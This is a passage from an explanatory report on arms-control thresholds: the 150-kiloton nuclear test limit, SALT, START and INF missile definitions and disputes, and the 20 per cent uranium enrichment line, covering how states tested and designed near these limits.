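Sykes improved his estimates by adding a second kind of seismic wave, Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust. Stations in Norway and Germany recorded these waves about 4,000 km away. He averaged the estimates from the two kinds of wave for 66 Soviet tests. With 95 per cent confidence, the random error was typically about 14 per cent, though the formula itself could be wrong by as much as 20 per cent.

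The yields of the Shagan River tests from 1976 to mid-1988 clustered around 40, 88 and 138 kilotons. Sykes attributes the 138-kiloton cluster mainly to the treaty. The earlier record supports this, because the Soviet Union conducted almost no tests between 120 and 400 kilotons in the 1970s. A group of tests just under 150 kilotons then appeared after larger ones became illegal.

American tests show a similar peak. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, published the distribution of actual American yields for 1980 to 1984, which peaks somewhat below 150 kilotons. Kidder explained that this was "partly the result of testing, at reduced yield, strategic weapons" that would otherwise have exceeded the limit. Sykes presumes that at least some of the Soviet tests near 138 kilotons had the same explanation. Without access to the secret yields, Evernden and Marsh reconstructed a similar American pattern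 from the published depth of each test, since engineers bury larger bombs deeper. By their rule, a 150-kiloton bomb goes about 2,400 feet down.

The centre of the Soviet cluster is less certain than its existence. If Sykes's formula were wrong by 20 per cent, the true centre could be anywhere from 115 to 165 kilotons. A centre slightly below the limit is plausible, however, because designers had reason to leave room for a higher yield than planned.

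Five Soviet tests had estimated yields above the limit: 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. All five were within about 13 per cent of 150, which is within the method's error. As Sykes's estimates became more precise, fewer tests appeared to exceed the limit and the highest estimates fell, as one would expect if the excess came from measurement error. Sykes could not rule out a violation of 10 per cent or less, but he thought he could confidently identify a test above about 190 kilotons, as he had with a Soviet explosion of July 1973, which he put at 193.

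### What the limit constrained

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union appears to have tested far above 150 kilotons after March 1976, which is an achievement for a treaty that the Senate had not approved and inspectors did not enforce. But the two countries carried out roughly 500 tests in the next 14 years, and the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the limits had not stopped them from developing new warheads.

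The reason is that modern warheads have two stages, a small nuclear explosive called the primary and a larger one, the secondary, which the primary ignites. Evernden and Marsh infer that the primaries yielded about 10 to 30 kilotons, so engineers could test them at full power and stay far below the limit. In 1986 a Pentagon official, Richard Wagner, told Congress that laboratories could also test a primary with a modified secondary that kept the total yield within the limit. Designers could then calculate how the complete weapon would perform.

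The Heritage Foundation objected that calculation was not good enough. The United States could no longer test the MX and Trident II warheads at full yield in their final form, and had returned to older designs that it had tested before the limit. The foundation also wanted new high-yield weapons to destroy Soviet missile silos. These objections are the best evidence that the treaty restrained anyone, since they come from opponents who described what the United States could not build. Still, more accurate missiles had made very high yields less important, and designers were getting better at predicting full yield from smaller tests.

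Soviet designers also kept advancing under the limit. Evernden and Marsh compared Soviet and American tests over time and found that the Soviet pattern of the late 1970s and early 1980s resembled the American one of five to ten years earlier. They concluded that Soviet warheads were becoming more sophisticated along the same path.

A single cap was too crude for peaceful explosions, because engineers digging a canal might need several at once. The companion treaty therefore allowed a group of them to total up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as each explosion stayed within 150. When the total exceeded 150, the other country had the right to have observers present to check each explosion separately.

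### The line at zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, forbids nuclear explosions of any size. A verifier only has to detect an explosion and show that it was nuclear, without estimating its yield. The ban also gives designers no room to work just under a limit, except where the parties disagree about what counts as an explosion.

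Small explosions are much harder to detect, especially when testers muffle them. A bomb hung in a large cavity pushes mostly on the air instead of directly on the rock, so it sends out much weaker seismic waves. This is called decoupling. The United States demonstrated it in Mississippi by setting off 0.38 kilotons in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in a salt dome. According to Sykes, a muffled 10-kiloton test in Soviet salt would have a magnitude of about 3.4. By his formula for salt, an unmuffled explosion of roughly 45 tons would have the same magnitude.

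In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that no country could credibly hide a test above 10 kilotons from a good monitoring network. From 1 or 2 kilotons up to 10, it thought the only plausible way to hide a test was in a large cavity in a salt dome, while smaller tests could be hidden in several ways. It suggested lowering the limit in steps as monitoring improved, perhaps starting at 10 kilotons. It accepted that no network could verify a complete ban down to the smallest explosion, but thought governments might reasonably sign one anyway.

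The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States reads it as forbidding any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Weapons laboratories may still use chemical explosives to compress plutonium as long as no such reaction starts. American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably not kept to this standard. Distant seismometers cannot identify a test that releases the energy of a few kilograms of TNT, so outsiders can do little to check this claim.

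In late October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and days later he said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing in secret. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), an arms control podcast, pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, carries out American nuclear tests, and that some people thought the president meant missile tests. Later statements from the vice president and the defense secretary did not clear this up. The experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and use the chance to catch up.

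The accusations against China continued in 2026. Rombach and Wirth treat them as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*, an analysis from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. The aim was to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear explosions, according to NNSA (2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that China allegedly conducts. The following week Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites.

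The 1996 treaty allows international on-site inspections only once it is in force. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 179 ratifications, but several countries whose ratification the treaty requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection in Namibia. In the Kommersant interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the monitoring network, said he was alarmed that states were considering a return to testing.

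## Missile size and range categories in the US–Soviet treaties

Unlike the 150-kiloton limit, which applied equally to all weapons tests, the treaties on long-range missiles set different rules for different categories, such as light and heavy or existing and new. A government could therefore gain as much by winning an argument about a missile's category as by changing its design.

### Light and heavy missiles

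In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the ABM treaty and the *Interim Agreement* (1972), which froze each side's launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) for five years. Most of these launchers were underground silos, which satellites could count. The United States also wanted to limit the size of the missiles in Soviet silos. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads, and American planners feared that enough warheads could destroy the American Minuteman missiles in their own silos. Article II of the agreement therefore banned converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones.

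The agreement did not define "heavy". On the day of signing, the American delegation said that it regretted the Soviet side's refusal to accept a common definition, and that it would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. According to a State Department report reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the Soviet delegation held that the agreement did not need a definition and made clear that it rejected the American one.

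The two sides did agree not to increase silo dimensions "significantly", which both delegations took to mean by more than 10 to 15 per cent. But they did not say whether a silo could grow by 15 per cent in depth, in width or in both. Making a silo 15 per cent deeper adds 15 per cent to its volume, making it 15 per cent wider adds 32 per cent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and doing both adds 52 per cent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that only one dimension could grow by the full amount, or possibly a combination of the two.

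The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in 1973 and soon began putting it in slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gives the SS-11 a volume of 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 about 100, an increase of 45 per cent. American intelligence found no silo that had grown by more than the permitted 10 to 15 per cent. Engineers could use some of the empty space between the missile and the silo wall. The paper also quotes the defence analyst Colin Gray on another method, which the SS-19 did not need. If compressed gas pushes the missile out before its engine lights, the silo needs less room for exhaust, and its usable width can increase by up to half.

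The missile's capability increased much more than its volume. The SS-11 had a throw-weight of 1,200 kg and the SS-19 had 4,350 kg, more than three and a half times as much, according to data the Soviet Union supplied for a later treaty in 1991. The SS-19 could carry six warheads aimed at separate targets, while an SS-11 could attack only one target.

The SS-19 was a case of avoidance, since the only text it conflicted with was the American statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. The State Department concluded that the missile's size did not violate the agreement, and said it had raised the matter in early 1975 to stress how important the distinction between light and heavy missiles was to the United States. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings* (1979), a report on how well American intelligence could monitor the next treaty, found that the missile had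 "circumvented the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained". The committee blamed a failure to predict that such a large missile would fit. Senator Gordon Humphrey, who opposed the next treaty, called the SS-19 an obvious circumvention of Article II in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980), and complained that the United States took about two years after the first test to question it.

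### The SS-19 becomes the limit

Negotiators spent the next seven years on a longer treaty, SALT II. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American working paper from November 1975, still lists the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved. The United States proposed counting a missile as heavy if its volume or throw-weight exceeds that of the largest non-heavy missile either side has deployed when the treaty is signed. This definition was circular until the two sides agreed which missiles were not heavy.

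The final text, the *SALT II Treaty* (1979), lists the SS-19 as the heaviest of the light ICBMs and classes any missile with a greater launch weight or throw-weight as heavy. This made a missile that the United States had regarded as heavy the upper limit of "light", and legalised every SS-19 already deployed. It also closed the loophole for anything larger and replaced volume with two measures more closely related to the danger a missile poses.

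SALT II rewrote the silo rule too. The American draft of 1975 would have let a silo grow by 15 per cent in width or depth, or by percentages of each that added up to 15. Widening alone would have added the most volume, 32 per cent. The treaty capped the increase in volume at 32 per cent and let each side choose how to use it. This kept the same maximum but stopped builders from exploiting the vagueness of "dimensions".

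The treaty still gave no number for the line between light and heavy missiles. It stated neither the launch weight nor the throw-weight of the SS-19, and Humphrey objected that the two governments had no agreed data on either. Each side had to rely on its own figures, although only the Soviet Union had weighed the missile.

SALT II also allowed each country to build one new light ICBM with up to ten warheads. Both countries built missiles that carried ten and were close in size to the SS-19, the existing Soviet missile that set the upper limit for light ICBMs. In the 1991 data, the American MX had a throw-weight of 3,950 kg and the Soviet SS-24 had 4,050 kg, or 91 and 93 per cent of the SS-19's 4,350 kg. The Minuteman III, previously the largest American light missile, had a throw-weight of 1,150 kg. By accepting the SS-19 as light, the United States had also made room for the MX. The two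 designs fit a pattern of clustering near a limit, though two is a small sample and both countries had other reasons to want large missiles.

### One new type

The Carter administration first proposed to ban all new types of ICBM, according to the newspaper article *Two Sticking Points of SALT*. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides agreed to allow one new type each. They then had to define how much an engineer could change an existing missile before it counted as a new type.

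Under the 1979 treaty, a missile was new if it differed from every ICBM flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in the fuel type (liquid or solid) of any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Once a country had test-launched its one permitted new missile 25 times, or begun to deploy it, those four measurements could not change by more than 5 per cent. This stopped a country from using its one permission to develop a series of different missiles.

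The drafters also tried to limit how much room single-warhead missiles had for additional warheads. If such a missile had a device for aiming its warhead, the warhead had to weigh at least half the total throw-weight. This banned, for example, a missile with an aiming device that could lift four times the weight of its one warhead.

In 1984 the Soviet Union declared the SS-24 its one new type. It had already begun to test another missile, the SS-25, which carried one warhead and travelled on a truck. Moscow said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a 1960s missile that also had three solid-fuel stages. The SS-25 would therefore meet the criteria for stages and fuel, so the dispute was over the 5 per cent tolerances.

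Washington said the SS-25 was a second new type. Gertz (1986) reported American findings, based on more than 20 flight tests, that it was a completely different missile from the SS-13 and carried 50 per cent more warhead weight. The Soviets claimed it was a modernised SS-13, which implied an increase of at most 5 per cent. The Reagan administration had also said in 1984 that, even if the SS-25 counted as an old type, its warhead weighed less than half the throw-weight on the one test that had yielded data. When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the deployment an "unquestionable violation", the Soviet spokesman Vladimir Lomeiko replied that nothing deployed "could be considered a breach of SALT II" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*).

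The two governments could not settle the matter from the record, because SALT II gave no measurements for the SS-13, of which the Soviet Union had deployed only 60. The two sides had exchanged counts of their launchers and bombers, but no missile sizes or weights. Humphrey had foreseen the problem in 1980, when he wrote that American estimates of the volume of Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about 10 per cent. If an old missile measures 100 units and its successor 105, exactly at the limit, an analyst who knows the old one only to within 10 per cent could put it anywhere from 90 to 110. Even with a perfect measurement of the successor, the change could then appear as anything from a 5 per cent decrease to a 17 per cent increase.

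But a 10 per cent error does not explain an apparent increase of 50 per cent. For the Soviet claim to be true, the United States would have had to underestimate the SS-13's throw-weight by about 30 per cent, or the two sides would have had to be counting different parts. The Soviet Union's own figures later supported the American case. In 1991 it listed the SS-13's throw-weight at 600 kg and the SS-25's at 1,000 kg, an increase of two-thirds. The 1991 treaty had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so the comparison is not exact, but the difference in method would have to be very large to bring the increase down to 5 per cent.

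Encryption made the baseline problem worse. During a test, a missile radios data about its engines and speed to the ground, and the other side can listen in. SALT II banned encrypting this data only when doing so impeded verification. *SALT Shakers*, another press article, explains that both governments wanted to protect their right to encrypt. A more specific rule would also have required the United States to reveal how much it could intercept. The Soviet Union encrypted far more after 1981, and in December 1985 the Reagan administration accused it of also concealing which missiles went with which launchers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* quotes the president's warning that this could make it harder to assess the "critical parameters" of future missiles.

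The SS-25 was an alleged, and probably real, violation of SALT II, but the treaty had no legal force. The United States never ratified it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each government promised to observe the treaty as long as the other did, and the United States withdrew its promise in 1986.

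### How START I redefined a new type

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, replaced the 5 per cent rule. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, an official American commentary, sets out the new tests.

| Change that makes a missile a new type | SALT II | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages, or liquid or solid fuel | Any | Any |
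| Launch weight | Over 5% | At least 10% |
| Length of the missile | Over 5% | At least 10%, without the front section |
| Length of the first stage | Not counted | At least 10% |
| Diameter | Over 5% | At least 5%, first stage only |
| Throw-weight | Over 5% | An increase of at least 21%, if the first stage's length also changes by at least 5% |

START I's wider tolerances were easier to verify than SALT II's, but they also suited a different incentive. SALT II limited new types, so a government wanted its new missile to count as an old one. START I allowed new types but limited the total number of warheads. To calculate that total, it counted every deployed missile as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type.

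A government might now want an old missile to count as new. Suppose each missile of a type counts as ten warheads. Its owner could put five on some of them, change a few minor parts and declare those missiles a new type with five. That would halve their count, and the owner could later put the other five warheads back. According to the American commentary, the definition was meant to require "significant effort", including engineering development and flight tests, before a missile could count as a new type. Moving a land-based missile to a submarine was not enough, even though its launcher would be different.

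START I also supplied the baseline that SALT II had lacked. The two sides exchanged the dimensions, launch weight and throw-weight of every type, and exhibited the missiles so that inspectors could check the data. If one country claimed a missile was a new type because its launch weight had changed, the other could have both the old and new missiles weighed. A claim based on throw-weight required a flight test to a specified range. The treaty banned encrypting test data, with a few exemptions, and banned recording it on board for later recovery.

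The drafters closed other gaps they could foresee. They banned the production of certain weapons instead of their development, because production is easier to detect and the two governments had disagreed about what "develop" meant in the ABM treaty. They also counted long-range missiles with conventional warheads toward the limits, so that neither side could exempt a missile by saying its warheads were not nuclear.

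These rules worked much better than SALT II's. START I listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types, each with its own figures, so the argument over which one descended from the other no longer mattered. A missile's throw-weight could still grow by a fifth without making it a new type.

### The 5,500-kilometre line and the SS-20

Among land-based ballistic missiles, all these treaties covered only intercontinental ones. SALT II set the boundary at 5,500 km, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. That distance was meaningful for the two superpowers but not for their allies, since a Soviet missile with a range of 5,000 km could reach every capital in western Europe without counting toward the treaties' limits.

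The Soviet SS-20, which entered service in the mid-1970s, was such a missile. The Heritage Foundation notes that it used the first two stages of the SS-16 ICBM. The State Department judged that it could hit the Aleutian Islands and western Alaska but none of the 48 contiguous states. A lighter payload or a third stage would have extended its range. According to the Heritage Foundation, analysts believed that the Soviet Union had tested it with about 900 kg of ballast, and that replacing the ballast with fuel could give it intercontinental range.

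To prevent this upgrade, the Soviet Union agreed in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, its third stage, its warhead section or the device that aimed the warhead. The State Department also expected to detect any flight test at intercontinental range, and saw no sign of one. But the SS-20 threatened Europe without any upgrade. In 1983 the United States began deploying its own intermediate-range missiles there, and the two governments eventually negotiated a treaty on the missiles that SALT had left out.

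### A ban on the middle

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Despite its name, it applied to conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

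A designer could avoid the INF Treaty's ban by building a missile that flew less than 500 km or more than 5,500 km. The treaty measured range in two ways. For a ballistic missile that it did not list by name, range meant the greatest distance the missile had flown in tests. For a cruise missile, range meant the distance it could fly in its standard design until its fuel ran out. The drafters took the cruise missile definition almost word for word from SALT II.

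### The Oka, just under the lower edge

The Oka, which NATO called the SS-23, was a mobile ballistic missile that the Soviet army introduced in the early 1980s. Soviet officials put its range at 400 km, which would have left it outside the treaty, while American officials put it at 500 km. Both could have been right, since any missile flies farther with a lighter warhead. The two governments never had to agree on a payload because the treaty listed the Oka by name among the missiles to be destroyed.

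Gorbachev accepted this in talks with US Secretary of State George Shultz in April 1987, despite opposition from his military, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 Okas. It gave up a missile that was legal by its own figures, so the case was neither avoidance nor a violation. Naming the missile spared both sides an argument about its range that they might never have settled, but Russian officers resented the concession for decades, and Russia later built the Iskander for much the same role.

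In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had 24 Oka missiles, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union had transferred them before signing the treaty and had not told the American negotiators. Moscow argued that it no longer owned them. American officials accused it of bad faith, which is closer to a charge of avoiding the treaty than of violating it.

### The RS-26, just over the upper edge

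Russia tested the RS-26, a mobile ballistic missile, four times between May 2012 and March 2015, after a failed launch in 2011. In the May 2012 test it flew about 5,800 km, from Plesetsk in northern Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula. In the other three it flew only about 2,000 km, well within the 500 to 5,500 km range that the INF Treaty banned.

The RS-26 was an ICBM under the INF Treaty's definition because its single long flight exceeded 5,500 km. It would therefore have counted under New START, the 2010 successor to START I. Russia said so, and the US government did not accuse it of a violation. Critics in Congress thought the missile was meant for targets in Europe, and analysts suspected that it had carried a light load on its long flight. The short tests are weaker evidence of a European role than they seem, since Russia often tests the Topol, an ICBM also known as the SS-25, over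 the same 2,000 km course.

If the RS-26 was meant for regional use, it is a clear case of avoidance, and later events suggest that it could at least serve that purpose. Russia reportedly shelved the missile in 2018. In November 2024 it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, roughly 800 km from the launch site, and the Pentagon said the design was based on the RS-26. The INF Treaty was no longer in force by then, so the strike broke no range limit.

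The drafters could have avoided this by tying range to payload, as the MTCR does. A test to 5,800 km with a light warhead shows that a missile can fly that far, but a test with a specified payload would have shown whether it was useful at that distance. The INF definition was easy to verify because radars can measure a flight, but it also meant that Russia needed only one flight to place a missile outside the treaty's limits.

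### The 9M729

The dispute that ended the treaty concerned a cruise missile. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. The treaty let either side test a cruise missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any distance. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each flight on its own looked permissible, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile of banned range.

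If this account is right, Russia violated the treaty, because the exemption did not cover a missile meant for launch from the ground. NATO's members backed the accusation in December 2018, but the United States did not publish the flight data, so outsiders could not verify the central claim.

Russia denied that its 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty. In January 2019 its defence ministry showed journalists and foreign military attachés the missile's container and launcher, and gave its maximum range as 480 km. Officers described the 9M729 as a modernised version of an earlier missile, the 9M728, with the same engine and fuel capacity. They said a heavier warhead had shortened its range by 10 km. American officials did not attend, arguing that a display could not show how far a missile flies. A cruise missile's range depends mainly on how much fuel it carries, which observers cannot judge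 from outside the container. Inspectors might have learned more, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

Russia also made accusations, the most serious about an American missile-defence base in Romania, whose launchers came from a naval design that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers on land lacked the equipment to do so. It left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and sixteen days later fired a Tomahawk more than 500 km from a ground-based version of the naval launcher. The Pentagon said this was not the system installed in Romania. The test made Russia's concern about an upgrade margin look reasonable, though it did not prove a past violation.

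Russia then said it would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges unless the United States did, but it abandoned that pledge in August 2025. At the end of October, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. Unnamed Ukrainian sources told Reuters that Russia had fired it 23 times since August and that one had flown more than 1,200 km, two and a half times the range Russia declared in 2019. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, and Russia could have added fuel capacity since the treaty ended, but the distance fits the American account far better than the Russian one.

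## Uranium enrichment limits and the 20 percent line

Limits on uranium apply at a much earlier stage than the limits on ships, missiles and nuclear tests, which applied to finished weapons. They restrict a material that can fuel a power station or, after more processing, a bomb.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind of atom that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the heavier atoms outwards. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is typically enriched to above 90 per cent.

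The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent. It classes uranium below that level as "indirect use" material, which would need further enrichment to be used in a weapon. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within about a month, but allow up to a year for low-enriched uranium. A country that has renounced nuclear weapons may still enrich past 20 per cent if it declares the material and lets inspectors check it.

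### A figure for reactor exports

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the United States prepared to export small research reactors. The policy required fuel "of less than weapons grade", but no official had decided what that meant. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the definition to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. On advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Hafstad considered uranium enriched to 10 per cent safe to export in any amount, and uranium between 10 and 20 per cent safe only if no country held more than a set quantity, which shrank as the enrichment rose.

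Hafstad went above 10 per cent to limit what reactor buyers would lose in cost and performance. Fuel at 20 per cent needed only about a fifth to a quarter more uranium-235 than the weapons-grade fuel in American research reactors, so the loss would be small. He relied on the cap on quantity to guard against the added risk.

The cap did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most buyers would want very low-power reactors and could manage with 10 per cent fuel, but many chose the maximum enrichment, and American companies sold them larger reactors that could each hold nearly as much uranium as the cap allowed a whole country. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20 per cent limit as well and began exporting weapons-grade fuel, almost 18 tons of it by 1978. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the United States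 and the Soviet Union used such reactors to win allies, and supplied about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons.

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, revived worries about proliferation. The United States returned to a 20 per cent enrichment limit for new exports, but nobody brought back the cap on quantity. In 1978 the United States also started a programme to develop low-enriched fuel for existing research reactors. In 1980 an international study led by the IAEA called 20 per cent "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability", although Hafstad had trusted the limit only in combination with the cap.

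The revived line reduced the use of bomb material in civilian reactors. *Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization* (2025), a conference abstract, credits the American-led effort with converting more than 70 research reactors to low-enriched fuel. Designers have also used this fuel in almost all new research reactors.

### Reactor fuel at 19.75 per cent

Many of the converted reactors run on fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, and designers of new power reactors now want the same figure. The quarter-point gap below 20 per cent presumably allows for small errors in blending and measurement. The industry calls uranium enriched to between roughly 10 and 20 per cent high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. More uranium-235 in the fuel lets a reactor be smaller or run longer before refuelling, and some proposed microreactors lose so many neutrons that they could not start without HALEU. Designers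 concerned only with performance would often go higher still, but highly enriched uranium brings far stricter controls and political opposition.

*How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?* (Prasad, 2024) lists TerraPower, X-energy, Kairos and Oklo among the companies pursuing HALEU. Fuel factories are adopting the 20 percent line too. In early 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed TRISO-X to make HALEU fuel in Tennessee. The 40-year licence covers uranium enriched to "less than 20 weight percent", according to the licence notice.

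American rules also have a line at 10 per cent, above which an enrichment plant must meet stricter security requirements. Urenco USA has permission to enrich up to that level (American Nuclear Society, *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent*). So the industry is settling at the top of both the 10 and 20 per cent categories.

### The dispute over large quantities

The 20 percent line was written for research reactors that used small amounts of fuel. A HALEU power reactor could hold from several hundred kilograms to many tonnes. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that one such reactor might contain enough material for a weapon without further enrichment. They pointed out that a former head of Los Alamos's theoretical division had told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent could be used in weapons.

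American security rules came to exempt uranium enriched below 20 percent, in any quantity, from the strictest protection. The original studies remain classified, so the explanation for this is partly a reconstruction. HALEU was rare, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several research reactors at once. An industry panel also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which is much more attractive to a bomb-maker, but uranium turned out to be plentiful and that shift never happened.

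Kemp and colleagues recommended keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 per cent. For designs that needed more, they recommended guarding large quantities as strictly as bomb-grade uranium. Current American and international rules never place HALEU above Category II, where the goal is to detect a theft early. In Category I, the top security category, the goal is to prevent theft. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, has since proposed a quantity at which HALEU would move into Category I, which would in effect restore Hafstad's second limit.

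The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It argued that making a weapon from reactor fuel would be extremely difficult, and for some fuels impossible. It also objected to the United States changing an international threshold on its own, and to a review whose recommended outcome was already known.

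The 60-year record is reassuring about safeguards, but it comes from reactors that held far less HALEU than the new designs would. The objection to acting alone applies more strongly to redefining weapons-usable uranium than to tightening security, which each country already sets for its own sites. The society was also right to criticise the claim in *Science* that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb", because the article gave no calculation to support it.

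Much of the disagreement is about how much a lower limit would harm nuclear technology. Kemp and colleagues expected a limit of 10 to 12 per cent to have modest economic effects on many reactors. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, consider the damage "real and meaningful" and want the limit to be set by weighing it against the reduction in risk. Hafstad made the same kind of trade-off in 1954, but for reactors that needed much less fuel.

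Official bodies have taken the concern seriously but have not changed the 20 percent line. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in 2023 that wider use of HALEU could worsen proliferation and security risks. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a new National Academies report. In *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*, Hruby (2025) listed fuel quantity as an important factor alongside enrichment.

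In June 2026 NRC (2026) proposed replacing its Category II security rules, which date from 1979. Plants would have to provide "prompt" rather than "early" detection of theft, and measures to delay thieves trying to take material in bulk. HALEU would remain in Category II. The same proposal would relax many other security rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticizes most of the proposal but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot". The union's support is unsurprising because Lyman works there.

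### Why distance from the line misleads

The 20 percent line is also a poor guide to how far a country is from weapons-grade uranium. Twenty is less than a quarter of the way to 90, but enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of that removal happens at low percentages. For example, suppose a process starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and never loses any of the seven.

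| Enrichment | Atoms left | Uranium-238 atoms removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3.67% | 191 | 809 |
| 20% | 35 | 965 |
| 60% | 12 | 988 |
| 90% | 8 | 992 |

Counting atoms gives only a rough estimate of the effort, because centrifuges separate the two uranium isotopes imperfectly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the work needed for weapons-grade material. Even ordinary power station fuel, which is enriched to well below 20 per cent, takes well over half of that work.

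How long a country would still need to make a bomb also depends on how much enriched uranium it has and how many centrifuges it can run. A country with a few grams of uranium enriched to 60 per cent may be further from a bomb than one with several tonnes at 4 per cent and a large enrichment plant.

### The Iran deal's combined limits

Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent in 2010, to fuel a research reactor in Tehran that the United States had supplied in the 1960s. The purpose was plausible and the material was still low-enriched, but enriching to that level put Iran much closer to weapons-grade uranium. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

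The American negotiators chose limits so that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, long enough for other governments to notice and respond. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's time before the deal was two to three months. No single limit could guarantee a year, so the negotiators combined three.

| | Before the talks | Under the deal | Duration |
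|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |

The limits on uranium stock and centrifuges reinforced each other. With 10,000 kg at 3.67 percent, Iran could have started with most of the enrichment work done. But 300 kg was too little for a bomb, so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of natural uranium as well, which would be slow with few centrifuges. The negotiators could also trade one limit against another, for example by allowing more centrifuges in exchange for a smaller stock.

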